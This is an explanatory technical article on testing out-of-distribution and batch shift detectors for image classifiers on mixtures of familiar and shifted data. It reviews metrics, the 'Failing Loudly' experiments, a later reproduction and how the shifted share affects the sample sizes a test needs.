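# Testing out-of-distribution detectors on mixtures of familiar and shifted data

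## What is a mixed test set, and when does a detector fail silently?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers train it on labelled examples and measure its accuracy on other examples from the same source. That accuracy holds only while the pictures in daily use resemble the training data. Those pictures often change because lenses get dirty, a hospital buys a new scanner, or users upload something unexpected. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives selfies and should reject them rather than label them as a dish.

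A mixed test set combines familiar and altered inputs in known proportions to test out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike a model's training data. The mixture imitates ordinary use, where most inputs are familiar and a few are strange, and the tester has a record of which are which. Testing the detectors matters because, as Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, deployed vision systems accept confident predictions automatically, so a confident error affects whatever the system does next.

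### Three images and one classifier

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses a hypothetical classifier with two classes, ape and bear. Suppose it receives three images.

The first image is a sharp photograph of an ape, of a breed included in the training data. It is an in-distribution (ID) input because it comes from the distribution that produced the training data. The second is the same photograph under heavy random noise. "Ape" is still the right answer, so this is covariate shift, a change in the inputs that doesn't change their correct labels. Other examples are blur, a new camera, and an ape of a breed missing from the training data. The third image shows a meerkat. The classifier has no class for it, so any answer is wrong. This is new-class shift. The noisy ape and the meerkat are both out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs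 because they come from distributions other than the original one.

Researchers disagree about what a detector should do with the noisy ape. Yang and colleagues report that in mainstream work, detectors are meant to find new classes, while the classifier is meant to handle covariate shift. They allow exceptions such as medical imaging, where rejecting any unusual input may be better. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone (2023)* follows the mainstream rule, so its detector should flag inputs from unknown classes and accept the rest. Jaeger and colleagues would count accepting the noisy ape as a failure only if the classifier gets the image wrong.

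### Scoring one input, or testing a batch

A per-input detector computes a score for a single image and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's highest class probability. Suppose this is 0.98 for the clean ape, 0.71 for the noisy ape and 0.93 for the meerkat, which the classifier labels "bear". If the detector raises an alarm for any score below 0.80, it flags the noisy ape but accepts the meerkat with the wrong label. Scores computed from the classifier's outputs are called confidence scores. A likelihood score comes from a separate generative model, which learns what the training images look like and assigns each new image a log-probability density. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection (2025)* formulates both approaches as a hypothesis test on a sample of one. The test assumes that the image came from the training distribution and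 rejects that assumption if the score is low enough.

A batch detector gives a single result for a whole group of images. It reduces each image to a few numbers, such as the classifier's probabilities for each class, and uses a statistical two-sample test to compare them with the same numbers for a reference group of in-distribution (ID) images. One common choice, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. The detector converts this gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had shifted, and reports a shift when the p-value falls below a preset level such as 0.05.

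Per-input detectors and batch detectors miss different kinds of shift. If a light blur lowers every confidence score from about 0.95 to about 0.90, no single image falls below the 0.80 threshold, but the change is clear across a few hundred images. One meerkat among a thousand apes and bears barely changes the batch statistics, but a good per-input detector may well flag it. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) tried to combine the two approaches by scoring every image in a window with a per-input method and running a t-test on the scores. They found that this could miss shifts in the population as a whole.

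The evidence on silent failure comes from two lines of research, one on batches and one on single inputs, and a result in one does not carry over to the other. The best-known work on batches is *Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), who state that their framework cannot determine whether a given sample is in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD). Research on single inputs is itself split. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* that one community looks for OOD inputs and another for the classifier's mistakes on ID inputs, mostly with separate benchmarks.

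### Building the test set

The tester starts with ID images that played no part in training, picks a fraction of them at random, and either alters those images or swaps them for images of unknown classes. A hidden label records which images changed. In symbols, if p is the familiar distribution and s the shifted one, the test images come from

q = (1 − δ)p + δs,

where δ is the shifted share. The formula extends to several kinds of shift at once. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* mixes handwritten digits (30%), corrupted versions of such digits (30%) and pictures of clothing (40%), so δ is 0.7. That mixture serves as unlabelled training material, but the recipe is the same.

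The designer sets three quantities.

- **Shifted share.** The usual benchmark for per-input detectors, as Zhang, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*, describe it, joins equal numbers of ID and OOD images, which fixes δ at 0.5. Batch studies often go lower. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation (2026)* includes a synthetic case with 10% contamination, and Rabanser and colleagues used shares of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0.
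- **Shift strength.** This is how much each shifted image changes, for example the standard deviation of the added noise. Jaeger and colleagues used 15 types of corruption at five intensities each.
- **Number of inputs.** A thousand images yield a thousand verdicts from a per-input detector and a single verdict from a batch detector. More images make the measured error rates of the first more precise. For the second they change the thing under test, because a larger batch makes a small shift easier to find.

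The share of images that are shifted and the strength of the shift are easy to confuse, since increasing either makes a test set "more shifted". Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on clean images, and we build two test sets of 1,000 images each. In the first, 100 images carry heavy noise and the classifier gets 70 of them wrong; with 45 errors on the 900 clean images, the total is 115. In the second, all 1,000 images carry light noise and accuracy falls to 88.5%, which also makes 115 errors. The drop in accuracy is therefore not enough to tell the two sets apart, though they pose nearly opposite problems for a detector. In the first set, a per-input detector has a fair chance of catching the 100 noisy images, while the other 900 look normal. In the second, no single image stands out, and the shift appears only as a small displacement of the whole group.

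### Two kinds of silent failure

For a single input, a silent failure is a wrong prediction that the system accepts without an alarm. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in this sense. For a batch, a silent failure is a shifted batch that passes the test.

A silent failure on a single input can occur without one on the batch, and vice versa. A classifier that is 95% accurate still misclassifies about 50 of 1,000 clean images. A batch test should not flag these images, because the data has not shifted, but every error that clears the confidence threshold is a silent failure on a single input. Conversely, a slight change in brightness might alter every image without changing any prediction. If the batch test passes those images, it has missed a real shift, even though the shift caused no errors.

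On single inputs there is another distinction to keep, between missing an OOD input and missing an error. The ape-and-bear classifier can produce all four combinations of prediction and alarm:

| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction right** | Clean ape labelled "ape"; noisy ape labelled "ape" | Noisy ape labelled "ape", answer withheld |
| **Prediction wrong** | Clean bear labelled "ape"; meerkat labelled "bear" (silent failures) | Noisy ape labelled "bear", answer withheld; meerkat labelled "bear", answer withheld |

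The detector accepted the noisy ape at the top left, which is OOD, but the classifier still labeled it correctly. It also accepted the clean bear at the bottom left, which is in-distribution but misclassified. Only the meerkat below the bear is a missed OOD input that was also misclassified. Jaeger and colleagues object that standard OOD benchmarks score a detector by where an image came from and ignore whether the classifier got it right, so a detector gets credit for accepting the misclassified bear. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection (2023)* addresses the same problem by reporting separate acceptance rates for covariate-shifted images that a detector should accept and those it should reject.

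### How to read the measures

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector ranks a random OOD input as more suspicious than a random ID input. Suppose three ID images have suspicion scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD images have 0.3 and 0.9. The detector orders five of the six ID-OOD pairs correctly and gets one wrong (0.3 against 0.4), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Ties count as one half, and guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty (2026)* notes that the best possible score for AUROC is the likelihood ratio, the density of OOD inputs at a point divided by the density of ID inputs. The ideal detector therefore depends on which OOD inputs will turn up, which nobody knows beforehand in practice.

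The same calculation can be applied to correct and incorrect predictions, with different results. *One Model, Many Behaviors (2026)*, a comparison across 56 models, reports that the highest class probability separates correct from incorrect predictions on ID images with an AUROC of 84.75%, and correctly classified ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.72%. The second figure falls sharply when the ID images are misclassified ones instead. Much of this score's apparent success at OOD detection therefore comes from detecting doubtful predictions.

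*In or Out? (2023)* defines **FPR95**, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, as the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. A lower FPR95 is better. For example, if a test set has 100 ID and 20 OOD images, and the threshold that accepts 95 ID images also accepts 8 OOD images, FPR95 is 40%.

Some authors swap the roles of ID and OOD inputs. They set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged. On the same data, catching 19 of the 20 OOD images might mean flagging 30 of the 100 ID images, for an "FPR95" of 30%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects (2023)* found papers that cite one another but switch between the two versions without explanation. *What Information Matters? (2026)* still uses the swapped version. Software libraries also differ, with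 `pytorch-ood` treating OOD inputs as the positive class and `detectors` treating ID inputs as the positive class. AUROC is the same under either convention, provided the direction of the score is reversed too.

**The risk-coverage curve** plots risk against coverage and needs no OOD inputs. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among those. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) gives an example using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The classifier's risk is about 0.29 when it answers everything and about 0.06 when it answers only the half it is more confident about.

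**AURC** is the area under that curve, or roughly the average risk over all thresholds; lower is better. For example, if five predictions in order of falling confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, accepting the first one, two, three, four and five gives risks of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average about 0.20. A perfect ordering, with both errors last, would give 0.13. If the first error were instead the most confident prediction, the classifier would still make two errors in five, but the AURC would rise to about 0.50.

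Traub and colleagues consider that jump a defect because the measure gives too much weight to a few highly confident errors. They propose dividing the accepted errors by all predictions instead of by the accepted ones. In the five-prediction example, this changes the two averages to 0.16 and 0.24, a much smaller rise. The change also altered the ranking of methods on five of their six datasets. Jaeger, who had recommended AURC as the primary measure two years earlier, co-wrote the proposal. AURC values from different studies are also hard to compare because the details of the calculation vary. For example, *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification (2026)* divides by the width of a coverage range that starts just above zero, and compares only results computed the same way.

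Testing on a mixed set also requires deciding what counts as an error when the system accepts OOD inputs. Li and colleagues count every accepted OOD input as a failure. If a system accepts 90 ID images, 5 of them misclassified, and 10 OOD images, its risk is 15/100 instead of 5/90. This rule can settle conflicts between the older measures. Of two networks that they trained on CIFAR-100, one had the better AUROC against OOD images and the other had the better AURC on ID images, and the joint measure favoured the second. The rule is right for meerkats, but it would count correctly classified noisy apes as failures. Under covariate shift, the tester therefore has to use the true labels and count only the images that the classifier got wrong.

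## What did "Failing Loudly" test, and what did it find?

Rabanser and colleagues studied how few unlabelled images a batch detector needs to detect a shift. They also explored, more tentatively, how to show an engineer what the shifted images look like and how to judge whether the shift is harmful. Each detector reduces the images to a few numbers and runs a two-sample test. The null hypothesis is p(x) = q(x), where p is the source distribution of the reference images and q is the target distribution of the batch.

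"Failing Loudly" reduces the number of dimensions because two-sample tests lose power as that number grows, and even small images have many dimensions. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers. A colour photograph from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, has 3,072 numbers.

### Using the classifier to detect the shift

One way to shrink an image is to run it through the classifier already in use and keep only the output. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) called this black-box shift detection in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They meant it for label shift, where classes become more or less common but the images within each class look the same. In their example, a pneumonia model trained in August finds the disease in 0.1% of patients, but in January the same model finds it in 5%, so the patients must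 have changed.

Under label shift, the share of images that receive the prediction ŷ is

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ | y) q(y), summed over the true classes y,

and the rates p(ŷ | y) stay fixed. Suppose the ape-and-bear classifier labels 90% of apes and 20% of bears as "ape". With equal numbers of each animal it answers "ape" 55% of the time. If apes rise to 80% of the images, that figure rises to 76%. The change would stay hidden only if the classifier's answers were unrelated to the truth, for instance if it labelled 60% of apes and 60% of bears as "ape". The general condition is that the confusion matrix, the table of predictions against true classes, must be invertible. Lipton and colleagues proved that, given this condition and a training set that covers every class, the predictions keep their frequencies if and only if the true classes do.

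For other kinds of shift, the guarantee holds in only one direction. If two groups of images come from the same distribution, so do the classifier's outputs. A real difference in outputs therefore always means that the images have shifted. But the images can also shift without changing the distribution of outputs, because very different images can produce the same output. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that any reduction has this weakness. They speculated that such shifts are very rare unless somebody constructs them on purpose, and they offered no defence against an adversary who does.

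Lipton and colleagues had tried the method on MNIST with one kind of shift, removing a fraction of the fives from one side of the comparison. With nothing removed, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. With half the fives removed, the test on classifier outputs had more power than a kernel test on the images, and training the classifier longer increased that power. Rabanser and colleagues then applied the method to shifts that break its main assumption.

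### Eight ways to represent an image

As a baseline, Rabanser and colleagues ran the test on raw pixels, without dimensionality reduction. Principal components analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the training images vary most and records each image's position along them. In matrix form, X̂ = XR, where each row of X is an image and each column of R is a direction. They kept K = 32 directions, which preserve about 80% of the variance on CIFAR-10.

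Sparse random projection uses the same product but fills R at random, which takes less computation. Each entry is +√(v/K) with probability 1/(2v), −√(v/K) with the same probability, and 0 otherwise. The paper gives v = 1/√D, where D is the number of pixel values, but that would make the probabilities larger than 1, so v must be √D. For MNIST, v = 28, so about 27 in every 28 entries are zero.

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder φ compresses an image to 32 numbers, and the decoder ψ rebuilds the image from them. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖X − ψ(φ(X))‖². Rabanser and colleagues used both a trained encoder and an untrained one, whose random starting weights make it a nonlinear random projection.

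Two more representations come from the ResNet-18 classifier. One is its softmax output, the list of ten class probabilities, and the other is only the predicted class.

The last is a domain classifier, a network trained to tell source images from target images. The tester splits both groups in half, trains the network on one half of each and measures its accuracy on the other halves. If the two distributions are identical, no network can beat guessing. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) had described this strategy as simple but relatively unexplored. The method's drawback is that the tester must train a new network for every new batch.

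### Four statistical tests

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test handles one number at a time. In symbols, the gap that it measures is

Z = sup |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|, taken over all values z,

where F_p(z) is the share of reference images whose number is at most z, and F_q(z) is the same share in the batch. Ten class probabilities require ten tests, and if the tests were independent, ten at the 0.05 level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by rejecting only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/K. That is 0.005 for ten softmax outputs, about 0.0016 for 32 components and about 0.00006 for the 784 pixels of a digit.

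These strict thresholds reduce power only modestly. With 1,000 images on each side, the standard large-sample formula requires a gap between the two curves of about 8 percentage points for softmax outputs and about 10 for raw pixels. The modest loss of power may partly explain why separate corrected tests did about as well as a joint test on all the numbers, a result that surprised Rabanser and colleagues.

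That joint test is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the definition

MMD(p, q) = sup (E_p[f(X)] − E_q[f(Y)]), taken over functions f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1,

which is the largest difference in average value that any function of limited size can produce between the two distributions. A kernel κ, a measure of similarity between two images, determines which functions are allowed. In practice the tester estimates the square of this quantity from pairs of images:

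MMD² = 1/(m² − m) Σ κ(x_i, x_j) + 1/(n² − n) Σ κ(x′_i, x′_j) − 2/(mn) Σ κ(x_i, x′_j).

The x are the m source images, the x′ are the n target images, and the two within-group sums don't pair any image with itself. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity across groups, so the result is near zero when the groups are alike. Rabanser and colleagues used κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), with σ set to the median distance between points. To get a p-value, the tester shuffles the images between the groups many times and counts how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one. The number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size, so the MMD experiments stop at 1,000 target images.

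For the winning class, the chi-squared test compares observed counts O with the counts E expected if source and target had the same class frequencies:

X² = Σ (O − E)²/E, with C − 1 degrees of freedom for C classes.

Suppose the classifier answers "ape" for 50 of 100 source images and 70 of 100 target images. The expected count is 60 in both groups, X² is 8.3, and the p-value is about 0.004.

The domain classifier needs only a binomial test of whether its accuracy on held-out images differs from 0.5. With 100 held-out images, above-chance accuracy is significant at the 0.05 level if the classifier gets at least 61 right.

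### The experiments

Rabanser and colleagues pooled each dataset and split it at random into training, validation and test images, then altered only the test images. The detectors compared the validation images with 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 10,000 test images at a significance level of 0.05. The researchers repeated each comparison on five random splits, keeping the training images the same, and included runs without shift to check for false alarms. They applied noise and geometric changes at three strengths and set δ to 10%, 50% and 100%.

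The results are "detection accuracies", a term that puzzled one of the conference reviewers of Rabanser and colleagues, who wanted to know how they had obtained it. The published figures fit a simple reading, that it is the share of shifted runs in which the test rejected. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses the same measure under the clearer name of shift-detection rate. Averaged over both datasets and all the simulated shifts, the results were:

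| Representation and test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, KS | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Untrained autoencoder, KS | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Raw pixels, KS | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Trained autoencoder, KS | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Random projection, KS | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| PCA, KS | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
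| Domain classifier, binomial | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Winning class, chi-squared | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| Softmax outputs, MMD | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.50 | not run |

KS tests on the softmax outputs did best overall, which is convenient because anyone who runs a classifier already has them. But the choice of test matters as much as the choice of representation. With MMD at 1,000 images, the softmax outputs came last and the untrained autoencoder came first.

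Rabanser and colleagues describe detection rates above 0.5 as better than chance. This is misleading for a significance test, because a test that didn't use the data would reject in about 5% of runs, not half. A detection rate of 0.3 is therefore evidence of sensitivity, although a monitor that misses 70% of shifted batches isn't much use.

### Strength, share and the 10% setting

The averages hide large differences between shifts. For KS tests on softmax outputs, the rates by type of shift were:

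| Shift | What changes | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Medium noise | Standard deviation 10 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Large noise | Standard deviation 100 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small image change | Rotation by 10°, slight move and zoom | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Medium image change | Rotation by 40°, larger move and zoom | 0.90 | 1.00 |
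| Large image change | Rotation by 90°, largest move and zoom | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial | Small pixel changes computed to fool a classifier | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Knock-out | Some images of one class removed | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Image change and knock-out | Half the images changed, some of one class removed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One class and image change | Only one class left, some images changed | 1.00 | 1.00 |

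Each detection rate comes from 30 runs (two datasets, three settings of δ and five splits), so the 0.10 for small noise means three detections in 30, hardly more than the number of false alarms expected at the 0.05 level. Ten times as many images didn't help. The noise levels presumably refer to pixel values from 0 to 255, where noise of size 1 is invisible. Large shifts needed far less data to detect. Across the four shifts that the authors class as large, the detection rate was already above one half with 20 images.

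Detection rates also rose with δ, the share of altered images. At 1,000 images, the rates were 0.54, 0.72 and 0.84 for δ of 10%, 50% and 100%. At 10%, the rate reached only 0.66 even with 10,000 images, because the unaltered majority dilutes the difference the altered images make.

The figure of 0.54 includes three types of shift in which δ is not the share of shifted images. In the knock-out shift, δ is the fraction of one class that the testers removed, so with ten classes a 10% setting removes only about 1% of the images. In the two combined shifts, half the images or the whole class balance changes whatever the value of δ, and the test detected both shifts in every run at 1,000 images. If all ten types count equally, as the published averages imply, the detection rate for the other seven types was between 0.34 and 0.49 at the 10% setting. It was probably near the top of that range, because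 a 1% knock-out is hard to detect and can have contributed few of the detections. A batch test with 1,000 images thus missed more than half of the true 10% mixtures.

Given the weak results at 10%, Rabanser and colleagues reasonably suggested that outlier detection might suit this setting better. They did not test any per-input detectors, and a second reviewer recommended adding comparisons from outside two-sample testing. The paper is therefore evidence that batch tests struggle when few images have changed, but it leaves open whether per-input detectors would do better on the same images. There is little reason to expect that they would when the change is small noise.

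### The 2026 reproduction

In October 2026, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues at the Turkish online retailer Trendyol repeated part of the study for their paper *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*. They mainly wanted to monitor the company's production data and used the image benchmark to check their code. They reran three tests: KS on each raw pixel, KS after sparse random projection, and MMD. They did not rerun the softmax-based test, so their results support the central finding of *Failing Loudly* only indirectly.

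For the three tests, the mean absolute difference from the published detection rates across all sample sizes was between 0.030 and 0.053. MMD at 1,000 images and pixel-wise KS at 10,000 each came within 0.007 of the published rate. The largest differences, about 0.14, were for random projection at 10 and 1,000 images. Pullu and colleagues attribute the difference at 10 images to the coarse p-values that such a small sample produces, but they cannot fully explain the one at 1,000.

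In the original results at 1,000 images, KS on softmax outputs scored at least 0.14 higher than KS on any of the other five representations, a gap far larger than the typical reproduction error. Those five all scored between 0.54 and 0.56, so their order probably isn't meaningful.

Pullu and colleagues also plotted median p-values against the number of test images, separately for each setting of δ. For Gaussian noise, pooled over the three strengths and both datasets, the median first fell below 0.05 at these sizes:

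| Test | 10% of images noisy | 50% noisy | 100% noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on each pixel | 10,000 | 200 | 50 |
| KS after random projection | above 0.05 throughout | not stated | 10,000 |
| MMD (run up to 1,000) | above 0.05 throughout | above 0.05 throughout | 1,000 |

Pullu and colleagues report no figure for random projection at 10%. That entry is inferred from their finding that random projection was the least sensitive of the three tests.

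Rotated, moved and zoomed images gave similar results. Pixel-wise KS and MMD crossed 0.05 with 200 or more images when all of them had changed, and with 500 or more when half had. When 10% had changed, no test crossed it at any sample size. The combined shifts were the exception. For these, pixel-wise KS and MMD crossed 0.05 with 50 or more images even at the 10% setting. Pullu and colleagues attribute this to images and labels changing together. If they kept the original recipe, though, far more than 10% of the batch had changed, which is a simpler explanation.

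They also separated the results for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which the original paper had averaged. With 1,000 images, all three tests detected every combined shift on MNIST but only about 60% of those on CIFAR-10.

They added a test that shows why the runs without a shift matter. It measures the sliced Wasserstein distance between the two groups and reports a shift whenever that distance exceeds a fixed value of 0.05. On batches with no shift, it raised an alarm in 50% to 100% of trials, depending on the batch size, so a high detection rate from this test would be worthless.

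### What softmax outputs can and cannot reveal

Softmax outputs can reveal a shift across a batch even when they can't show whether a single image has shifted. The light blur, for example, lowered every confidence score only a little. The KS test only needs a change in how often each value occurs. With 1,000 images, a gap of 10 percentage points between the distributions of one class's probabilities is enough to detect a shift, even after the Bonferroni correction.

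This also helps explain why the full list of probabilities did much better than the predicted class alone (0.79 against 0.57 at 10,000 images). A blur that slightly lowers many probabilities may leave every predicted class unchanged.

The advantage of testing softmax outputs instead of pixels is clearest on adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, Pullu and colleagues found that both KS tests detected none of these shifts at 1,000 images and MMD detected 7%, because the attack barely alters the distribution of each pixel. The softmax-based test in Rabanser and colleagues detected 83% over the two datasets. The attack is designed to change the classifier's output, which this test compares.

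Later papers still use the method. Bar-Shalom and colleagues found it very effective on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, when they paired it with a stronger classifier, but they objected to the amount of computation needed to compare every new window with the whole reference set. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses it as a baseline for models that classify tables of data.

The softmax-based test is weak at detecting shifts that barely change the classifier's outputs. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, compared softmax-based KS tests with MMD on image features, using X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. When the proportion of patients with a disease changed, the softmax-based test was clearly better. When the proportion of men and women in the chest X-rays changed, it detected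 fewer than 5% of the shifts. When the mix of mammography scanners changed, it detected 25% with 250 examinations, against at least 80% for MMD on features from any trained encoder. The outputs of a classifier trained to find disease should depend little on the scanner. The ranking in *Failing Loudly* therefore depends on its choice of shifts, most of which change a classifier's outputs.

### MNIST's own split

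Rabanser and colleagues also ran their detectors on the original training and test splits of several datasets, expecting no shift. The tests nevertheless detected a shift on MNIST. Many of the images that the domain classifier ranked as most typical of the test set were sixes. On average, the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and better centred. A KS test comparing the pixels of the two groups gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The researchers chose to test sixes after looking at the data, which normally weakens a p-value, but a further correction for ten possible digits would still leave the result significant.

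How MNIST was made may explain this. *Cold Case* (2019), a reconstruction of the dataset's history, records that its creators wanted training and test sets with similar distributions. They also used different writers for each set. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) reports that 539 people wrote the training digits and 535 others wrote the test digits. Handwriting varies from person to person, so two sets of writers can differ in ways that randomly dividing the images would have evened out. The main experiments avoid this problem because Rabanser and colleagues reshuffled all the images first.

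### Judging harm by labelling the strangest images

The shift in the sixes was real but made no practical difference to the classifier. To distinguish such shifts from harmful ones, Rabanser and colleagues proposed using the domain classifier again. If the binomial test shows that the domain classifier can tell source from target, the tester ranks the target images by how confidently it assigns them to the target. A person labels the top-ranked images, and the tester checks the original classifier's answers against those labels. If its accuracy is lower than a user-set tolerance allows, the tester treats the shift as harmful.

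The method classified a medium image change on MNIST as harmful, but it classified a change of viewing angle on COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects from all sides, as harmless. With views from 0° to 175° as the source and from 180° to 355° as the target, the tests correctly detected a shift, but the classifier still performed well on the new angles. "Failing Loudly" reports that the method needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there are images, or about 10 to 100 labels for a batch of 10,000.

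Those few labels do not measure accuracy on the whole batch, however, because they come from its most unusual images. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of clean images and 50% of shifted ones. If a tenth of the batch has shifted, overall accuracy is 90.5%, a fall of 4.5 points. But the top of the ranking might consist entirely of shifted images, where accuracy falls by 45 points. An engineer who tolerates a loss of 5 points and judges by those images would wrongly call the shift harmful. The engineer could also wrongly call a shift harmless if the most distinctive images have a harmless mark, such as a new date stamp, while a less conspicuous blur causes errors in other images.

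The submitted draft of "Failing Loudly" described accuracy under this method as a worst-case bound. One reviewer disputed that and called the approach preliminary, and the published version omits the claim. Later methods try to judge whether a shift is harmful without fresh labels. At 100 images, the softmax-based test detected 47% of shifts and the domain classifier only 21%, so an engineer may often learn that a batch has shifted before the domain classifier can usefully rank images for labelling.

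## How does the share of shifted inputs change what a detector can see?

The batch tests in *Failing Loudly* did worst when only 10% of a batch was shifted. The mixture formula predicts how much a small share of shifted inputs weakens such a test and how many extra inputs are needed to compensate. For a per-input detector, the share usually doesn't change the scores, but it determines how many alarms are correct and how many wrong answers the detector misses.

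### Dilution in a batch

Take any single number that a batch detector computes from an image, such as the probability of "ape". Let F_p be the cumulative distribution of that number on clean inputs, and F_s the same on shifted inputs. Because the batch follows q = (1 − δ)p + δs, its cumulative distribution is a weighted average of the two:

F_q = (1 − δ)F_p + δF_s, and therefore F_p − F_q = δ(F_p − F_s).

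When a fraction δ of a batch is shifted, the gap between the cumulative score distributions of the batch and the clean reference is, at every score, δ times the gap between those of shifted and clean inputs. The KS distance is the largest such gap, so it is also multiplied by δ. If the KS distance between clean and shifted scores is 0.5, a batch with 10% shifted inputs is only 0.05 from the reference.

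The same argument works for MMD, which compares averages. For any function f, E_p[f] − E_q[f] = δ(E_p[f] − E_s[f]), so MMD is proportional to δ and squared MMD to δ². When 10% of the inputs are shifted, squared MMD is 1% of its value when all of them are. This scaling is exact for a fixed kernel, but Rabanser and colleagues set the kernel's width from the pooled data, so the width could change slightly with δ in their experiments.

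The KS distance between a mixed batch's scores and clean scores is therefore the shifted share times the KS distance between shifted and clean scores. A stronger shift can make up for a small share only up to a point, because the distance between shifted and clean scores cannot exceed 1. If 10% of the batch is shifted, the batch's KS distance is at most 0.1, however strong the shift.

### How many inputs the test needs

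With n inputs in each sample, a KS test at the 0.05 level rejects when the observed gap between the samples' cumulative distributions exceeds about 1.358√(2/n). If the clean and shifted score distributions have a KS distance of 0.5, and a share δ of the inputs in one sample is shifted, the expected gap is 0.5δ. This equals the threshold when n ≈ 14.75/δ², so halving the share quadruples the inputs needed. The Bonferroni correction for ten softmax outputs raises the constant from 1.358 to 1.731, which increases the inputs needed by about 62% at every share.

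| Shifted share | Expected gap | Inputs per sample, one test | Inputs per sample, ten corrected tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 15 | 24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 59 | 96 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 1,480 | 2,400 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 148,000 | 240,000 |

These sample sizes give roughly even odds of detection, because the observed gap scatters around the true one and exceeds the critical value in about half of all batches. The odds are somewhat better than even because the test uses the largest gap anywhere on the curve. Detecting the shift in nine batches out of ten takes at most a little over twice as many inputs, or about 3,200 for a 10% share. MMD follows the same 1/δ² rule, since random fluctuations in its squared estimate shrink as 1/n when nothing has shifted, while the signal scales as δ².

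The reproduction by Pullu and colleagues fits this pattern. As predicted, their pixel-wise KS tests needed four times as many images when half were noisy as when all were. When 10% are noisy, the rule predicts 100 times as many images as for a full shift, or 5,000. The tests needed 10,000, but the original design included no sample sizes between 1,000 and 10,000.

A larger reference set reduces the number of new inputs needed to detect a given share, but its size still limits how small a share the test can detect. When the two samples differ in size, the critical value is 1.358√(1/n + 1/m), where n is the number of new inputs and m is the number of reference inputs. With 10,000 reference inputs, the batch with a 10% share needs about 800 inputs instead of 1,480. But the critical value cannot fall below 0.0136, however many new inputs arrive, and the expected gap for a 1% share is 0.005. In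 this example, the engineer cannot detect a share below about 2.7% without collecting more reference data.

### One per-input detector at three shares

The KS distance also has a meaning for a per-input detector. It is the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the fraction of shifted inputs flagged and the fraction of clean inputs flagged. Consider a detector that raises an alarm on 5% of ID inputs and catches 60% of OOD inputs, a difference of 55 points. Suppose that the OOD inputs belong to new classes, so the classifier gets every one of them wrong, and that it also mislabels 4% of the ID inputs that the detector accepts. The results for 10,000 inputs are:

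| | 1% shifted | 10% shifted | 50% shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs caught | 60 | 600 | 3,000 |
| OOD inputs missed | 40 | 400 | 2,000 |
| False alarms | 495 | 450 | 250 |
| Fraction of alarms that are right | 11% | 57% | 92% |
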